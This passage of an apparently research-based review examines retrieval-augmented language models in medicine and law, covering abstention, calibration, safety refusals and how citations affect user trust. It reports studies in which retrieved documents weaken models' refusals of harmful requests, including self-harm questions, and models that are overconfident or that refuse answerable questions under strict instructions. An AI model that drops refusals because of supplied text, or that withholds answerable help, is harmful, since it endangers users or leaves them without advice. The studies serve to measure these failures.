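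Other errors arise when the model turns a page into an answer. Wong and colleagues asked about the complications of the same 28 procedures. Only 4% of Google's answers and 5% of Perplexity's gave any figures on how often complications occur, and only 6% and 10% mentioned the procedure's benefits. Some of the sources had emphasised the benefits and described the risks as minimal. Some answers about disputed diagnoses also left out a controversy that their sources discussed. Limiting the search to approved sites would exclude the stem cell clinics but not prevent these omissions, because the model could still leave out information from a hospital's balanced page.

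Someone who opened those pages could have read the missing context, but the study didn't test how many people would open them or what they would conclude. A patient who reads only the first few lines of a search result might be no better informed than one who reads the AI summary.

Language models without web access are poor at recognising retracted papers. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three of them on the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted papers. They wrongly labelled 82% to 88% of the papers as not retracted, depending on the model. Retrieval could correct this because retraction notices are online, but it can also bring a retracted paper into an answer that would otherwise not have used it. No study has measured which effect is larger.

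The best evidence that retrieval itself can cause a model to misapply a source is still Kim and colleagues' comparison of the same model with and without retrieval. In that comparison, a retrieved passage apparently led GPT-4o to misjudge a normal prolactin level. No one seems to have run the equivalent test for selective sourcing. That would mean asking one model the same slanted health questions with and without web search, then having doctors judge what each answer left out.

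## Does retrieval make a model answer when it should decline?

When a search returns nothing useful, the safest reply may be that there is not enough evidence. A medical system would often have reason to say so, since Kim and colleagues' search found no relevant passage for 31% of their questions. In several tests, models declined less often when given passages, and many gave wrong answers when the passages were insufficient. But a strict instruction can make a model refuse questions it could easily answer.

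Abstention means declining to answer because the available evidence is not enough. A model may also decline because it should not help with the request, for example when someone asks how to hurt another person. A better source would justify answering a question about a drug dose, but not a request for help with a crime.

### When the retrieved text is enough

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a test for missing evidence. A question has sufficient context if the passages allow a plausible answer to it, and insufficient context if they are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. For example, if someone asks which country Ali lives in, a passage that mentions only that he lives in Paris is insufficient, because there is a Paris in France and another in Texas. The context is sufficient if the passage adds that he took the train from Paris to Marseille at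 the weekend.

The test doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, so a system can run it while a user waits. For the same reason, a passage with a wrong answer, such as an outdated dose, can count as sufficient. The test can therefore detect that a search failed, but not that the system misapplied a source.

People used this definition to label 115 deliberately difficult questions and their passages, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched 93% of their labels. The passages were insufficient for 52 of the questions. The table shows how five models responded to those 52, and how often they were wrong on the other 63.

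| Model | Correct, insufficient text | Declined, insufficient text | Wrong, insufficient text | Wrong, sufficient text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% | 12.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% | 25.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% | 14.3% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made very few mistakes when the answer was in the passages. When it wasn't, Claude still answered almost half of the questions, and about four in five of those answers were wrong. So a model that answers accurately from adequate sources may still fail to decline when its sources are inadequate. These models all date from 2024, and the rates for current ones may be quite different.

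Joren and colleagues also found that models abstained less with retrieval than without it. Claude's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this decline is desirable, because retrieval can give models the information they need to answer. The Gemini figures come from questions whose answers change over time, and the retrieved pages contained enough information to answer 77.4% of them.

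On questions that require combining several facts, retrieval cut abstentions by a smaller model, Mistral 7B, from 29.8% to 11.8% and raised its correct answers from 6.6% to 28.8%. Wrong answers fell only slightly, from 63.6% to 59.4%. On HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the same model abstained slightly more often with retrieval (9.2%) than without it (7.6%). Retrieval doesn't always reduce abstention, and where it does, many of the additional answers can be right.

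### Deciding when to answer

Declining whenever the retrieved passages are insufficient would lose many correct answers. On standard benchmarks, the stronger models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Some of these answers came from training, some needed only one missing fact from the passages, and some were correct yes-or-no guesses.

Joren and colleagues therefore combine the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. A simple statistical model, a logistic regression, turns the two into a score, and the system declines when the score is below a threshold that its builder chooses. Two measures describe the result:

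coverage = questions answered / all questions

selective accuracy = correct answers / questions answered

In an invented example, a system answers all 100 questions and gets 60 right. Its builder then has it decline the 30 with the lowest scores, of which 24 would have been wrong. Coverage falls to 70%, and selective accuracy rises from 60% to 77% (54/70), but users lose six correct answers. A builder can set a high threshold for questions about drug doses and a low one for questions about opening hours.

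Using the sufficiency label together with confidence, rather than confidence alone, raised the share of correct answers among the questions the models chose to answer. The largest gain was between 2% and 10%, depending on the model. The label made no difference for Gemma on the multi-step questions, probably because Gemma got so few of them right (18.4%) that most of its errors could already be identified from its confidence.

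A tool that declines many questions can still often be wrong when it does answer. Ask Practical Law AI often declined to answer in Magesh and colleagues' legal test, but almost half of its complete answers contained a hallucination.

Training a model to abstain proved difficult. Joren and colleagues retrained Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples, replacing the answer with "I don't know" in 400 whose passages were insufficient to answer the question. On the multi-step questions, the retrained model abstained 2.2% of the time, down from 11.8%, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. The other 1,600 examples all had an answer, which may have taught it to answer almost everything.

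### How instructions change the balance

An instruction can have a much larger effect than that training did. Fasolino (2026, *In RAG We Trust?*) told a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to answer only from the supplied text and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". Most of the questions were about famous people and places. In a comparison run without any text, the model could answer from its own knowledge. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

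| Text supplied | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 0% | 16.3% |
| Clean retrieved passages | 77.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| True but irrelevant passages | 0% | 100% | 0% |

When given irrelevant passages, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs, although it could answer most of the questions from memory. Even with clean passages, it sometimes declined to answer questions it had answered without them. When Fasolino asked which team Colin Kaepernick had played for, the model correctly named the San Francisco 49ers without passages but replied "Not enough information" with the retrieved passages.

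Fasolino emphasises that the model was more accurate without retrieval, but it also gave more wrong answers that way. The strict instruction may therefore have made it safer where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. A lawyer whose research tool finds nothing can look elsewhere, but a health chatbot endangers the user if it refuses to say that crushing chest pain needs an ambulance because its search returned irrelevant pages.

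The experiment had only 37 different questions, and other models don't follow the same instruction as strictly. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) gave eleven models harmless factual questions with five random Wikipedia passages and told them to use only those passages. A model that followed this instruction would have got almost none right. Llama-3-8B, a close relative of Fasolino's model, answered 0.3% correctly and GPT-4o 2.9%, but Llama-2-70B answered 21.1% correctly and Phi-3-Medium 28.8%, so the latter two clearly drew on memory. A low score doesn't prove that a model abstained, though, because it may have guessed wrong instead.

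Requiring an answer creates the opposite problem. In September 2026, Sánchez's *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* tested models from six leading companies by having them search folders of invented financial documents. The reply format required an answer, a confidence score and a list of supporting files. With the full folder, GPT-5.6-sol used up its search budget in about 20% of runs and had to answer anyway. It was right in 44% of these runs, compared with 88% when it answered freely. Anthropic's Fable 5 used up its budget in 55% of runs and was right in 72% of them, compared with 87% when it answered freely.

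The forced questions were probably harder, which would explain part of the gap. But a system that must fill in an answer box can't report that it found nothing. Irrelevant files also caused errors when the model wasn't forced to answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro never ran out of budget, but its share of wrong answers rose from 14.8% with only the relevant documents to 32.5% with the full folder.

### Does retrieval make models overconfident?

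If a model answers when it should have declined, a low confidence score could still warn the user. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 of them (75%) right. It gives another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 22 of them (55%) right. The expected calibration error averages the two gaps, weighted by the number of answers:

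0.60 × |0.75 − 0.90| + 0.40 × |0.55 − 0.60| = 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11

A calibration error of zero is perfect, but a low error doesn't make the scores useful for deciding when to abstain. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which answers to withhold. To measure how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones, researchers use the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

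Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared the confidence of a very small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with and without search on questions it got wrong either way. Its average confidence in these wrong answers rose from 87.9% without search to 90.1% with it on one set of general questions, and from 85.9% to 91.1% on another. After the team trained the model to search, the figures reached 94.8% and 96.7%. That training could have raised confidence by itself, so the increases before training are a better estimate of the effect of search.

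Search also made the model more accurate. On the first set, the share of correct answers rose from 15.5% to 34.3% before any training. Users would therefore see fewer wrong answers, but the model would state the remaining ones slightly more confidently.

Irrelevant text may be part of the reason. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, gave four small open models a passage with the right answer, then added two more passages. When the added passages were useless, average confidence rose. When they contradicted the right answer, confidence stayed about the same but no longer matched accuracy. With ordinary search results, the models' average calibration error exceeded 0.4. The experiment didn't test the models without any passages, so it shows the effect of bad passages but can't establish whether retrieval as a whole made calibration worse.

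*Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ozaki, Kato and colleagues, 2024) is older but is the closest medical comparison. It tested nine models on medical exam questions and measured confidence as the probability that a model assigned to its chosen option, which users normally don't see. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-72B when the documents came after the question. The average confidence is calculated from the paper's separate figures for right and wrong answers.

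| Documents supplied | Accuracy | Average confidence | Reported calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | about 63% | 4.0 |
| The explanation of the right answer | 93.2% | about 84% | 8.8 |
| Three irrelevant documents | 44.7% | about 64% | 18.7 |

Calibration worsened with both kinds of document. The model was too cautious when given the right explanation. With irrelevant documents, its accuracy fell by 16 points but its confidence hardly changed, so it became overconfident when it had the most reason to abstain. Other models reacted differently. For example, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy dropped from 59% to 21% even with the right explanation, which looks more like a problem with the prompt than an effect of retrieval.

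Other evidence is mixed. *Retrieval-Augmented Language Models for Clinical Decision Support* reports that retrieval improved the classification of inherited immune disorders, but warns that the models tended to be overconfident. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* found that several strong models, including OpenAI's o1, were overconfident about clinical problems even without any documents. *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of AI forecasting, found that search sometimes made forecasts worse, but cites work by Lacombe and colleagues in which search improved calibration on general questions. No one seems to have measured calibration with and without retrieval for legal advice.

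Even badly calibrated confidence scores can help a system decide when to abstain. In *BrowseConf* (2025), which tested AI agents on difficult web searches, the best model was right only 53% of the time when it reported 90% to 94% confidence. But its accuracy was close to zero when it reported confidence below 70%, so a system could have withheld those answers and lost very few correct ones.

This method may not work on specialist medical questions. In *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, She, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined the related decision of whether to search at all. Some systems save time by searching only when the model is unsure of the answer it gives without searching. On US licensing exam questions, Qwen2.5-32B's confidence separated its right and wrong answers fairly well (an AUROC of 0.78), but retrieval raised its accuracy by only 2.4 points.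 On the specialist questions of MedXpertQA, retrieval raised accuracy from 14.8% to 26.0%, but the model's confidence was little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.51).

She and colleagues then asked five much larger models from 2026 to rate their own confidence. For Qwen3.7-Plus, the AUROC was 0.87 on the licensing questions and 0.61 on the specialist ones. For GLM-5.1 it fell from 0.84 to 0.54, and for DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 0.54 to 0.41, which is worse than chance. The licensing figures are shaky because each model got only 8 to 26 of those 200 questions wrong. The specialist figures are more reliable because they include many more errors.

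She and colleagues recommend always searching when nobody has checked the model's calibration in the field concerned. That is a sensible rule for when to search, but it doesn't settle when the model should decline to answer. Even with retrieval, Qwen2.5-32B got 74% of the specialist questions wrong. The model's confidence would be a poor guide to when to decline such questions, so a separate check of whether the retrieved passages are sufficient could be more useful, though the study did not test one.

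### Requests that a model should refuse

Retrieval can also weaken a model's refusal to help with harmful requests. Unlike mistaken advice, an answer to such a request can be dangerous because it is accurate.

An and colleagues asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without passages from Wikipedia, and had an automated checker judge the answers. Retrieval markedly changed how eight of the models behaved, mostly for the worse. The share of Llama-3-8B's answers judged unsafe rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share changed little, from 0.3% to about 1%, an estimate based on its separate rates for safe and unsafe passages.

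Harmful passages explain only a small part of the increase. Only 5.3% of the sets of passages contained a harmful answer, and 81.8% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came with passages that the checkers had rated safe. In some cases, the model misused harmless material, such as by turning a document on countering climate change denial into a speech promoting denial. In others, it added information from memory that it would have withheld without the passages. An and colleagues suspect that safety training, which mostly uses questions without documents, doesn't carry over well to summarising sources.

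The study's definition of unsafe answers also includes unauthorised legal advice and tailored financial advice. The researchers acknowledge that answering legal questions may be appropriate for a system built on statutes. Part of the measured increase could therefore be answers that a legal research tool is supposed to give.

In An and colleagues' experiment, the search determined which passages each model received. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) instead chose the documents, to separate the possible causes. They asked five open models 346 harmful questions in four conditions: without documents, with a document that contained the answer, with documents on the same topic but without the answer, and with random harmless documents. The table shows how often each model correctly answered the harmful questions, so lower is better.

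| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Three automated checkers also judged, by majority vote, whether each answer was unsafe. Unsafe answers were most common in every model when a document contained the answer, and least common with random documents. Long prompts alone therefore don't explain the loss of safety. Documents on the same topic made Qwen clearly less safe and Phi slightly less safe, while the other three models gave unsafe answers about as often as they did without documents, or less often. An and colleagues' finding that harmless documents can lead to unsafe answers thus holds for only some models.

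The benchmark leaves out medical and legal advice because what counts as harmful in those areas depends heavily on context. It does include suicide and self-harm, which people may well bring to a health chatbot. Ministral and Qwen gave markedly more harmful answers to questions on these topics when a document contained the information.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser also recorded why the models refused. Without documents, Phi refused one question about causing fatal accidents because the request was harmful, and it suggested where to seek support. With random documents about gardening, it refused the same question because the documents did not cover it. A safety test that counts only refusals would score both replies the same, but the second kind of refusal may disappear once the search finds a page with the answer. Across all questions, Phi gave the harmful answer 3.2% of the time with random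 documents and 41.0% of the time when the documents contained the answer.

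## Do citations make people believe wrong answers?

People rate AI answers as slightly more trustworthy when they come with citations, even if some of the links are bad, but they don't necessarily accept more wrong answers. In an experiment with 308 people, sources made participants less likely to accept wrong answers, apparently because the sources revealed the mistakes. But retrieval also produces errors that reading the source would not reveal, and researchers have barely tested how people respond to those.

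### Trust, agreement and action

Suppose a chatbot tells a tenant that she has 30 days to appeal against an eviction order, when she really has 10. A researcher could measure her trust in the answer by asking her to rate it from 1 to 7, her agreement with the wrong answer by asking how many days she has, or her actions by waiting to see whether she appeals in time.

Trust, belief and harm don't always occur together. The tenant might give the answer a middling trust rating of 4 and still believe it because she has nothing better to go on. She might also believe it and come to no harm because she appeals the next day. The harm formula in the first section uses the share of wrong answers that people accept, which a trust rating doesn't measure.

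Most experiments on citations measured trust, and only a few measured whether people agreed with wrong answers. None followed people with a real medical or legal problem to see what they did.

### What citations do to trust

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran the largest of these experiments. In March and April 2024 they showed 4,927 US adults nine answers written by Google's AI, on subjects from gun control to vaccines for adults. Six randomly assigned groups saw the same text in different forms. One saw the plain AI answer, another saw it with links to its references, and a third saw it presented as an ordinary search result that involved no AI. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was. Li and Aral reversed the bias rating and averaged the five.

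Links raised average trust by 0.091 points, equivalent to one person in eleven rating the answer a full point higher. Willingness to share the answer with a friend rose by 0.121 points. The main analysis overstates the certainty of these results because it treats each person's nine ratings as independent. Li and Aral also ran a more cautious test, reshuffling people among the groups 500 times to see how often chance alone would produce such differences. The p-values were 0.03 for trust and 0.04 for sharing, so the effects are probably real, though small.

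That test did not support one of the paper's main findings, that participants trusted AI answers less than the same text presented as a search result. The average difference was 0.043 points, but differences of this size often arose by chance (p = 0.27). There is stronger evidence that participants were less willing to share the AI answers, with a difference of 0.141 points (p = 0.02).

Li and Aral conclude that references increase trust even when they are invalid or invented, but their test was narrower than that conclusion. In some answers, they replaced one link with a bad one and left the text and the other links unchanged. Trust fell by 0.021 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.05 to a rise of about 0.01, so one bad link probably cancels at most about half of the trust that links add.

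The bad link was broken in five of the seven answers used for this comparison and led to an irrelevant page in the other two. An irrelevant page is closer to the unsupported citations that retrieval systems produce. The estimate for those two answers is so imprecise (from −0.14 to +0.12) that an irrelevant link could have cancelled the whole gain.

The two remaining answers were wrong to begin with. When asked about government policy to fight inflation, Google's AI included measures against deflation, such as higher public spending, and cited an article on fighting deflation. Links significantly raised trust in this answer, even though readers could have spotted the mistake from the article's subject. The other answer said that a tetanus booster every ten years is recommended for people aged 19 to 26, while the cited article recommended it for a much wider age range. Links did not significantly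 raise trust in that answer. Links had a significant effect for only three of the nine topics, though the estimates for single topics are less precise than the overall estimate.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found a larger effect in a smaller experiment. Each of 303 people asked a chatbot built on GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average rating was 7.73 among people who saw answers without citations, 8.10 among those who saw one citation, and 8.17 among those who saw five. The difference between one and five was not significant.

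For some participants, the links led to pages that a Google search had returned for the answer. For others, the software picked links at random from other people's questions. The abstract states that the increase in trust "held true even when the citations were random", but the published analysis does not establish this. In the main regression, having a citation adds 0.394 points and having a random one subtracts 0.268, so the difference between random citations and none is

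0.394 − 0.268 = 0.126 points

Ding and colleagues don't test whether this differs from zero. A rough calculation from the average ratings, using the same gap between random and relevant citations, gives about 0.26 points instead. The only direct comparison is between answers whose random citations people had checked, which averaged 7.55, and answers without citations, which averaged 7.73. The difference was not significant (p = 0.38). But people may have checked because they already doubted the answer, so this is weak evidence about people who didn't check.

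The experiment's design supports the claim better than its statistics do. Citations appeared only as numbers in brackets, and people had to hover over a number to see the web address. They did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8%. In the other 90%, random and relevant citations looked the same, so they should have affected trust equally, unless an earlier check had left someone with doubts.

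This is also a reason to doubt that random citations caused the full 0.268-point penalty. If the penalty came only from the tenth of answers that people checked, trust in those answers would have had to fall by about 2.7 points, and it clearly didn't. Part of the penalty is probably a chance difference between the people in the two groups. The regression would make such a difference look more certain than it is, because it treats all ten ratings from one person as independent. Li and Aral's main analysis does the same with its nine ratings per person.

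Neither experiment can show how often citations lead people to accept a mistake. Ding and colleagues didn't record which answers were right, so people may have placed some or all of the extra trust in correct answers.

### When the source gives the mistake away

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured agreement as well as ratings, and their results suggest the opposite. They gave 308 US adults eight hard factual questions, each with an answer from a fictional AI system called Theta. Participants didn't know that half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half of the answers came with three links to sources, and half came with a paragraph explaining the answer. The table shows how often participants' final answers matched Theta's.

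| What people saw | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When Theta gave no explanation, adding sources raised agreement with its right answers by six points and lowered agreement with its wrong answers by ten. The six-point rise was not significant by itself, but the difference between the two changes was significant (p = 0.002). Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong.

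Real chatbots nearly always explain their answers, so the last two rows are closer to ordinary use. In those rows, adding sources reduced agreement with wrong answers from 82.8% to 76.9%. Agreement was 78.2% when wrong answers had neither an explanation nor sources, so the sources did little more than cancel the persuasive effect of the explanation.

When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources led fewer people to accept the answer but raised the rating for how well Theta justified it from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7. Participants' confidence in their own final answer also rose, from 4.92 to 5.43. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65.3% to 47.1%, which fits Peng and Feng's suggestion that a citation can act as a "stopping cue". The ratings alone would have suggested that sources make wrong answers more convincing.

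Sources could protect people here because they were real, relevant and mostly accurate. For example, one question asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The wrong version of Theta's answer said yes, but the links led to population statistics from which readers could work out that the true share is just under half. Kim and colleagues found the sources for wrong answers by asking the search engine Perplexity why the wrong answer was correct, and it still returned pages with the right facts. In written comments, 45 participants said they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with the sources.

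This explains most of the apparent conflict with the trust experiments. Citations suggest that an answer has some backing, which tends to raise trust ratings, but only people who read the sources get evidence about whether the answer is true. Their effect on belief in wrong answers therefore depends on how many people read the sources and what they find there.

Explanations can also reveal mistakes. Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, but still concluded that Brazil had more than two thirds of the continent's population. People agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory wrong answers and 83.3% of the consistent ones.

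The experiment can show only so much about advice because its questions were unusual. The researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of pilot participants could answer, so the wrong answer often looked more plausible than the right one. That is why agreement with bare answers was higher when Theta was wrong. Each question also had a single correct answer that someone could quickly check on a reference page. It usually takes more work to determine whether a drug is safe for a particular patient or whether a rule covers a particular tenancy.

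### When the source seems to agree

This protection probably fails when the system has misapplied a source or chosen its sources selectively, because the page a reader opens would seem to confirm the answer, as with GPT-4o's mistake about a normal prolactin level.

People usually still gave the wrong answer after opening sources that contradicted Theta. When Theta was wrong and people opened at least one source, they answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when they opened none. Part of this 13-point difference may reflect who chose to click, since more careful people may do better anyway. If the sources had appeared to agree with Theta, people who opened them would have had less reason to change their minds, and some who doubted the answer might have accepted it.

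The best evidence comes from the dermatology study described earlier, in which Chanda and colleagues asked physicians to judge whether the citations supported the tool's recommendation. Physicians who thought they did were more likely to defer to the recommendation, even when it was wrong. Chanda and colleagues reason that no source could have supported a wrong recommendation, so the physicians must have seen support that wasn't there. That assumes the sources were correct and applied to the patient, but an outdated guideline, for example, can support bad advice.

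The finding does not establish that physicians deferred to recommendations because the citations seemed to support them. The researchers recorded how physicians judged the citations but did not vary them. Physicians who already agreed with a recommendation may have judged its sources more favourably. Wrong recommendations were also uncommon, so the estimates for them are imprecise. The physicians worked on written cases instead of treating patients.

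### How often people check

A source can only expose a mistake if somebody looks at it. Most participants in these experiments rarely did, although the rates depend on what counts as a check. Ding and colleagues counted hovering over a citation to see its web address as a check. By that generous standard, 42% of the people with citations checked at least once in ten answers. They were more likely to check with five citations than with one, even though the extra citations didn't significantly raise their trust.

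People gave lower trust ratings to answers they checked, but it isn't clear whether they checked because they were suspicious or became suspicious because of what they saw. Finding a random link did not noticeably lower people's trust in the chatbot's later answers. Similarly, Li and Aral found that people whose first answer contained a bad link trusted that answer, and the later ones, about as much as other people did.

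In Kim and colleagues' Theta experiment, people opened a source for 26% of the answers that included sources, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. The team had earlier watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. Those people clicked on sources in 64% of cases. The researchers note that thinking aloud can change how people behave, so studies of this kind may overestimate how carefully people check answers at home.

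Checking sources helped these 16 people but did not always prevent mistakes. In 11 cases they reached the right answer after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and they had checked sources in seven of those. In four of the 30 cases where they checked sources, they still agreed with a wrong answer.

How a system displays its sources affects how much of them people see. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) had 394 people research a policy question with a chatbot and write a short essay. One group saw no sources. The others saw them in a list they had to open, in a card that appeared when they pointed at a citation, at the foot of each reply, or in a sidebar next to the text.

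People rarely opened the sources. Over conversations of at least four questions, the average number of clicks per person ranged from 0.32 with the pop-up card to 0.85 with the list they had to open. They moved the mouse over source cards more often, on average 24 times with the sidebar, 27 times with the list at the foot, and four or five times with the other two displays. They may have felt no need to open the page when they could read a short extract on the card. A reader can spot an irrelevant source from an extract, but the extract can easily leave out the condition that makes the source wrong for a particular patient.

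The sidebar was also the only display that significantly changed how far people agreed with claims about the topic, compared with showing no sources (a coefficient of 1.89, p < 0.05). He and Liu suggest that a display that keeps sources in view may make answers more persuasive. The result needs care. If the statistical model counts citations from zero, as it appears to, 1.89 is the estimated effect of a sidebar with no citations in it, and the estimate falls by 0.06 with each citation. In a later experiment with the same chatbot model, people saw about 26 citations on average, which would bring the effect down to

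1.89 − 26 × 0.06 = 0.33

The 0.06 figure is uncertain, so the effect at a realistic number of citations could be anywhere from zero to sizeable. The topics were open questions, such as whether the US should provide universal health care, so a change in agreement did not mean that someone had come to believe a wrong answer. None of the displays by itself significantly raised the chatbot's credibility, but with fewer than 80 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Li and Aral measured.

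That later experiment, *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026), gave people unusually strong encouragement to check sources. All 372 participants watched a video on how to view the sources, and their essays had to cite at least four. Even so, they opened fewer than one source per exchange with the chatbot. People with the pop-up cards cited 5.4 sources on average but opened a source only 1.2 times, so they must have cited most of their sources without reading them. They spent an average of 23 seconds per session reading sources, while people with the list they had to open spent 69 seconds.

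Trust did not differ significantly between the four displays, but essay quality depended on the number of citations. An automated grader scored the essays for critical thinking, including how well they combined sources and weighed evidence. With few citations, people with the sidebar scored lower than people with the list they had to open, but their scores improved as citations increased. Based on the published coefficients, the two groups would score the same at about 18 citations (0.36 / 0.02). Extra sources may therefore help people think critically when the layout keeps each source beside the claim it supports, but this interpretation is tentative because it rests on one machine-graded experiment.

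### Which material helps people find errors

When people do look, what they see makes a large difference. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to mark 15 AI-generated claims about three news articles on threatened animals as correct or incorrect. On average, 30% were wrong. One group could open the full article. A second saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording. A third saw an explanation written by an AI model, which the researchers described as a check by "a different AI".

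People accepted 71.5% of the answers when shown the full article, 64.7% when shown the retrieved paragraphs and 86.5% when shown the AI explanation. Since 70% of the answers were right, the ideal acceptance rate was about 70%. The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy (85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8%, respectively), but they made very different mistakes.

The number of errors that each group caught follows from the published averages. Write r for the share of right answers that people accepted and w for the share of wrong answers that they caught. Then

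accuracy = 0.7 × r + 0.3 × w

acceptance = 0.7 × r + 0.3 × (1 − w)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives w = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6. For the full article, w is (0.857 − 0.715 + 0.3) / 0.6 = 74%. The table gives the same calculation for all three groups. The last two columns show the mistakes people would make on 100 answers if 30 were wrong.

| Material | Time per correct judgement | Wrong answers caught | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
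|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 74% | 8 | 6 |
| Three retrieved paragraphs | 33 seconds | 81% | 6 | 11 |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 40% | 18 | 1 |

People with the AI explanation accepted about three times as many wrong answers as people with the retrieved paragraphs. They were also the quickest and trusted the AI most (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other groups). But the retrieved paragraphs led people to reject more right answers. That would matter if a patient ignored a correct warning because the retrieved paragraphs did not include it.

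The study's design made the explanations more likely to mislead. The researchers told the model to justify the answer it was given, right or wrong, although it sometimes objected to a wrong one anyway. Participants thought they were reading an independent check. An AI tool built to look for errors might do much better. But ordinary chatbots work in a similar way to the model in the study, stating a conclusion and then arguing for it. The result also agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that explanations make wrong answers more convincing.

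For simple facts, such as where a study took place, people's accuracy hardly depended on the material they were given. For lists and summaries, such as a study's main finding, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with the AI explanation. They were also more accurate than people with the retrieved paragraphs, but that difference could be due to chance. Medical and legal advice is usually closer to a summary than to a single fact.

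These figures describe people who used the material, because Irons and colleagues excluded any article for which a participant hadn't opened it and recruited replacements for participants who skipped too much. With real chatbots, people usually skip the sources. The wrong answers also contradicted the article, for example by placing a Scottish study in Canada. Like the Theta experiment, this one measured how well people catch mistakes that the source can reveal, but didn't test mistakes that the source appears to confirm.

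### The missing experiment in health and law

No published experiment seems to have given patients, clinicians or people with legal problems the same wrong advice with and without citations and measured whether they accepted it. The closest is Li and Aral's experiment, in which one group saw the wrong tetanus answer with references and another saw it without them. But the participants were members of the public rating an answer they hadn't asked for, and nobody asked them at what age they would get a booster.

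Other health experiments varied features other than citations. *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* compared trust in correct and incorrect health information with and without bold text. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, the format changed how credible people found false medical information, and experience with technology did not protect them. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) varied features of the message and whether the advice came from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. An experiment on medical searches, listed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), paired wrong answers with different expressions of uncertainty.

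*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) varied the number of citations, but it changed the number of facts and statistics at the same time. If the more detailed answers changed more minds, the citations may not have contributed.

There is even less evidence on legal advice. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) comes closer to measuring action, because it asked people how willing they would be to act on advice from ChatGPT and from British lawyers about traffic, planning and property law. People favoured ChatGPT's advice, but the study apparently did not test the effect of citations.

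People who describe their own cases online don't often mention checking the AI's answers. In *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about AI legal advice, 17.3% of the posts reported independent verification, and 13.1% documented invented or incorrect law or citations. Some people may have checked without saying so, and people who post may differ from those who don't. The figures don't separate answers with citations from answers without them.

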